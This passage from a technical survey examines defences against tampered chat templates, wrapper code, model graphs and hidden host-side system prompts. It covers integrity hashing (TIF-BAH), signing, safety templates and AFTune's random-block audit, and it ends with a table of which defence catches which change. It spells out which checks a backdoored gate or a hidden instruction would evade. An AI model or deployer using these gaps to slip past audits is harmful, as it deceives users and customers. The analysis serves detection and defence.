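Code that changes token scores during generation would pass both this check and the one on the rendered prompt, because the prompt is clean and the user receives exactly what the engine produced. A deployer could look for such code by running the same prompt on a trusted engine and comparing the outputs, with both engines set to pick the most likely token. Small calculation differences would cause some mismatches, so one different word wouldn't prove tampering.

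### TIF-BAH and the defences in its paper

Arif and colleagues propose a defence, TIF-BAH, that checks the wrapper itself before each answer. Its Template Integrity Filter normalises the wrapper's text, hashes it and compares the hash with a trusted value. If the two differ, the filter blocks the wrapper and the user gets a neutral version of the output. For each answer, the Behavioral Attestation Header logs the wrapper's hash and whether the gate opened.

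The team reports that TIF-BAH neutralised their attack in a controlled deployment and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They give no detection rate and don't include TIF-BAH in their comparison of defences. The reported delay of under 0.5% is for the attack's own gate, but is plausible for the defence too, since both hash the same short file.

The trusted value has to come from a clean wrapper. If a company computes it from a downloaded file that has already been tampered with, TIF-BAH will protect the attacker's version. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend taking the value from a signed release or a company's list of approved files.

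The formula also omits the metadata, although the paper says that TIF-BAH verifies both the wrapper and the metadata. Normalising removes indentation, which in Python determines which lines a condition controls, so changing only the indentation could make a Sunday notice appear every day without changing the hash. Hashing the exact files, including the metadata, would close both gaps but cause a false alarm whenever someone tidied the spacing.

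The table shows how often the change was still visible after each of the other defences, across the same fifteen models as before.

| Defence | What it examines | Lowest and highest rate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.90–1.00 | 0.94 |
| Metadata inspector | Readable conditions in the metadata | 0.71–0.80 | 0.76 |
| Wrapper scanner | Text of the wrapper | 0.69–0.78 | 0.74 |
| PromptShield | Prompts and generated text | 0.66–0.76 | 0.71 |
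| Sigstore, partial signing | Signed files, without the wrapper or metadata | 0.73–0.82 | 0.78 |

These results are hard to interpret. Partial signing doesn't examine the wrapper, so it shouldn't stop any banners, yet the banner rate fell from 0.94 to 0.78. The metadata inspector and the wrapper scanner read the same files whichever model is running, so each should stop the banner either always or never, but they stopped it in about a fifth of cases.

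The differences between defences are also suspiciously regular. For all fifteen models, the rate with the wrapper scanner is exactly 0.02 lower than with the metadata inspector. Separate measurements would normally vary more, and the paper doesn't explain the pattern. Arif and colleagues attribute the lower rates to rendering, parsing and filtering by the defences. The figures are too doubtful to rank the four defences.

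The team's separate account of what each defence can block is more convincing, because it follows from which files each defence reads and doesn't rely on the measured rates. In this account, signing the full bundle stops the gate, the wrapper scanner partly stops it, and the metadata inspector, PromptShield and partial signing don't stop it.

### Using the template to make a model safer

A deployer can also use the template as a safety control. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that remove imitation role markers from the user's message, so that users can't pass off their own text as a system message. The templates then put the message inside a block labelled as untrusted. The team tested seven models, each with 100 malicious prompts and 100 ordinary questions.

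| Setup | Malicious prompts refused, mean |
|---|---|
| No additions | 61.1% |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | 67.1% |
| Safety template | 69.4% |
| Both | 73.4% |

The 12.5% gain mentioned earlier from combining the two is in percentage points, and the results for individual models average 12.3 points. The safety template alone accounts for about 8 points.

The combination didn't help every model equally. Llama-3.1 refused 73% of malicious prompts with the safety system prompt but only 63% with both measures. Mistral refused 29% with or without the safety template, and 46% with both measures. The models refused almost none of the ordinary questions, but these were factual questions from SQuAD, so the test doesn't show whether the models became too cautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous.

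Safety instructions in a template protect a model from malicious users but not from a malicious repackager, who can delete them as easily as add a backdoor. A comparison with the publisher's template would also flag these instructions as unexpected edits. Fogel and colleagues therefore argue for controlling who writes templates instead of limiting what templates can do.

### What a customer of a hosted model can verify

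A customer who can't see the host's files needs other evidence of what the host ran. In theory, the host could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that supplying one can add up to 15 minutes for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights.

Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't alter. In attestation, the hardware signs a hash of the code loaded there, so a remote customer can check which code is running. But large models usually need more memory than such an environment has.

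AFTune, a system by Jin and colleagues, avoids this limit by checking only parts of the calculation. It divides the model's layers into blocks. The host runs the model on its normal hardware, stores the numbers that pass between blocks, and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer later chooses a block at random, and a trusted environment loads it, checks the stored numbers against the hashes and repeats the block's calculation. The host must send the hashes before it knows which block the customer will choose, so it can't prepare a false record for only that block.

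Suppose the record contains 1,000 blocks and the host altered *k* of them. If the customer checks 10 blocks, the chance of finding at least one altered block is approximately:

P(detect) ≈ 1 − (1 − *k*/1,000)<sup>10</sup>

An audit has about a 65% chance of catching a change to 100 blocks, but only a 1% chance if one block is altered, so a customer would need many audits to have a good chance of catching a small change. Jin and colleagues argue that even a modest chance of detection deters a host, since being caught once would destroy customers' trust.

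The repeated calculation never matches the original perfectly, because different hardware rounds differently. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the rounding differences were so large that an attacker could hide a change among them. With 32-bit numbers, they were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. A host that normally serves its model at 16 bits would therefore have to use a format that needs more computation to give customers a reliable audit.

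AFTune checks *f* in the formula from the first section. It shows that a particular input passed through a particular model and gave a particular output. A customer who sends a finished prompt can detect a hidden system prompt by computing the finished prompt's tokens and comparing them with the ones in the record. If the host builds the prompt and the customer can't check it, the audit will pass despite a hidden instruction, because the model will have processed that instruction correctly. The customer must also compare the audited output with the answer that arrived, because the host could edit the text after the model generates it.

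Checking *t* and *g* should be easier in one respect, because templates and wrapper code are far smaller than a model. A host could run them inside a trusted environment and let customers verify their hashes. If xAI had done this with the prompts it published for Grok, users could have checked that the servers used the same text. As with a signature, somebody would still have to read the text to know whether it was harmless, and the host would have to show that every request passed through the protected code.

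A model's provider could sign each answer together with the request it received, so that an app could detect whether a router had changed either one. This would need the provider's cooperation, and the check would also flag harmless routers that convert requests between formats.

### Which defence reaches which change

| Defence | Altered template | Altered post-generation code | Altered graph | Hidden prompt at a host |
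|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the publisher's files | Shows every edit, including harmless ones | Same, if the publisher supplied the code | Same, if done before optimisation | No files to compare |
| Scan for suspicious patterns | Finds designs that fit its rules | May find readable triggers | May find added operations | No files to scan |
| Language model as judge | GPT-4o flagged 5 of 40 at least once | Not tested by Wang and colleagues | Not tested by Wang and colleagues | No files to judge |
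| Signature over the whole package | Shows edits made after signing | Shows edits made after signing | Shows edits made after signing | No package to verify |
| Check on the rendered prompt | Shows added text when the trigger is present | No | No | Only the host can run it |
| Comparison of raw and delivered text | No | Shows the change when it happens | No | No |
| TIF-BAH | Only if the hash covers the template | Blocks a wrapper that differs from the trusted one | No | No |
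| Recalculation of random blocks | Only if the customer knows the correct prompt | Only if the customer compares the audited and delivered text | Yes, if the sample includes an altered block | Only if the customer knows the full prompt |
| Attestation of the template, prompt and code | Shows which template ran | Shows which code ran | Only if it covers the graph too | Shows which prompt ran, if the host publishes it |
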